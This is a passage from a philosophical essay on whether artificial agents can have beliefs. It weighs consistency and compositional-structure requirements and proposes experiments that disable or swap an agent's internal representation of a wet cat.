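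Queloz argues that a thinker must strive for this kind of order but needn't achieve it. By striving he means a robust tendency to produce consistent thoughts and correct conflicts, which doesn't require consciousness or even desires. A stick looks straight in the air and bent when half of it is under water. Someone completely indifferent to the conflict, he says, would not be treating these as two appearances of one stick. Queloz would therefore hesitate to attribute beliefs to a language model that asserted something and its opposite and showed no tendency to resolve the conflict.

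Belief probably requires some consistency. If an agent's states constantly contradicted each other, no possible situation would make them all true, and it would be hard to identify the conditions for successful action that Whyte's formula requires. Occasional contradictions are much less of a problem, especially when the two beliefs rarely affect the same action, and people live with many of them.

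The rest of the ideal seems unnecessary for belief. Someone can believe that the cat is wet without having any general principles about cats or water, and people often have large gaps in what they know. Queloz himself allows for an unsystematic thinker who is still bothered by contradictions. He also points out that the parts of the ideal can conflict, since covering more cases may require more principles, so belief could hardly require maximizing every part.

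### A test that combines both kinds of evidence

Researchers could learn much more about the wet cat by changing the agent's internal state during the held-out tests. For an artificial agent, the procedure might look like this:

1. Find the pattern that seems to represent the cat, using only the trained pairings, in which the cat is hungry, outdoors or ill.
2. Disable that pattern. The agent's thoughts about the cat should suffer, while its 25 thoughts about the others should not.
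3. When the cat is asleep, replace the cat's pattern with Ben's. The agent should fetch what Ben needs when he is asleep. Its training included neither pairing, so it can't rely on a practised response.
4. When Anna is wet, replace her pattern with the cat's, and see whether the agent fetches the cat's towel.

The fourth step helps locate the original failure. If the agent fetches the cat's towel, it can combine the two parts and act on the result, so it probably went wrong when it looked at the wet cat. If it still fails, researchers can give it more time and suppress any competing response. They should also check that it wants to dry the cat. If nothing helps, the gap is probably real. The experiment would be far harder to do with an animal.

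Suppose the cat's pattern passes the second and third steps, but the agent can't think that the cat is wet even with every obstacle removed. Suppose the agent also uses its other 29 thoughts for many purposes and revises them when it learns something new. This would count against requiring full recombination, because the critic would have to deny that the agent has one of two concepts that work well everywhere else. The critic could still deny it, since no experiment can settle what the word "belief" should cover. A stable gap like this in people would count more strongly against the requirement, because we already know that people have beliefs.

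The view that belief requires limited recombination would face a serious problem if an agent passed all ten tests and used its thoughts flexibly, but those thoughts shared no parts. Changing what represented the cat in one thought would then have no effect on the agent's other four thoughts about the cat. Carruthers would have to deny beliefs to an agent that behaved just like a believer, or give up his requirement that beliefs have parts. Researchers would need to search very thoroughly before concluding that the thoughts shared no parts, since they can easily miss a part in an entangled state.

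The view that belief needs no structure is harder to find evidence against, because its defenders don't predict whether an agent will have parts. But they need states without parts to combine with many desires. Researchers could split the first agent's pattern for the cat into separate copies, one for each thought, while leaving its trained responses intact. They could then give it a new goal, such as keeping the cat off the bed when it is wet. If agents altered like this could never use what they had stored for new goals, and recovered when researchers restored the shared pattern, parts would start to look necessary for meeting Whyte's formula. A defender could reply that a large enough lookup table could still meet the formula, but would then be relying on an agent that nobody had built.
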